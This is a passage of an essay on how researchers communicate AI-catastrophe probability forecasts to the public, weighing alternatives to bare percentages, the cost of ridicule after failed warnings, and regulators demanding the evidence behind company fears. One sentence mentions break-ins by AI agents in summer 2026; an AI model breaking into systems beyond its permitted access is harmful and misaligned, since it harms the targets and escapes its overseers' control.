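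Valentine (2026), in the LessWrong post *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains why the numbers mislead. In Valentine's own circle, "20%" means roughly that something is unlikely but far from impossible. But most percentages that the public hears from experts, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving an operation, come from an established procedure. Valentine draws a comparison with a financial adviser who tells a client that their savings have a 0.05% chance of being wiped out, and later admits to guessing. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the figure.

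Valentine considers four alternatives for researchers and finds a drawback in each. Researchers could explain that no good model exists before giving their number, but journalists will quote only the number. They could say "a small but serious chance", which leaves out their estimate. They could quote a survey's median, which isn't their own view. Or they could decline to give a figure and call the risk far too high, which conveys very little.

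Part of the case for publishing forecasts is that withholding them is also dangerous. In *AI #194* (2026), Mowshowitz warns that some people are preparing to declare everyone who feared a catastrophe in 2027 discredited if none happens, partly to scare others out of giving warnings. He thinks such forecasters should lose some credibility, but only about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, after he gave Donald Trump a real chance when others were 99% sure of Clinton. If forecasters expect ridicule whenever an unlikely disaster doesn't happen, the public will hear only from those who are certain.

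Vivid warnings also get more attention than measured ones. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* notes that the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 received far less coverage than Coxon's resignation, although the break-ins had actually happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think the warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that they crowd out better-founded concerns. Their explanation for the reaction to Coxon is that the public learned that many executives think the danger is high and are racing to build superintelligence anyway, which suggests another reason to publish.

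A forecast doesn't have to be accurate to justify a government asking for the evidence behind it. Hubinger's ">10%" is excellent evidence of what Anthropic's head of alignment science believes, even though it is weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. If a drug company's head of safety said its next product had a 10% chance of killing every patient, a regulator wouldn't need to agree before asking to see the test results. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* similarly argues that people should listen when the companies themselves raise the alarm. A government could require Anthropic to show independent inspectors the evidence behind its researchers' fears, and could explain that demand to people who think the risk is zero.
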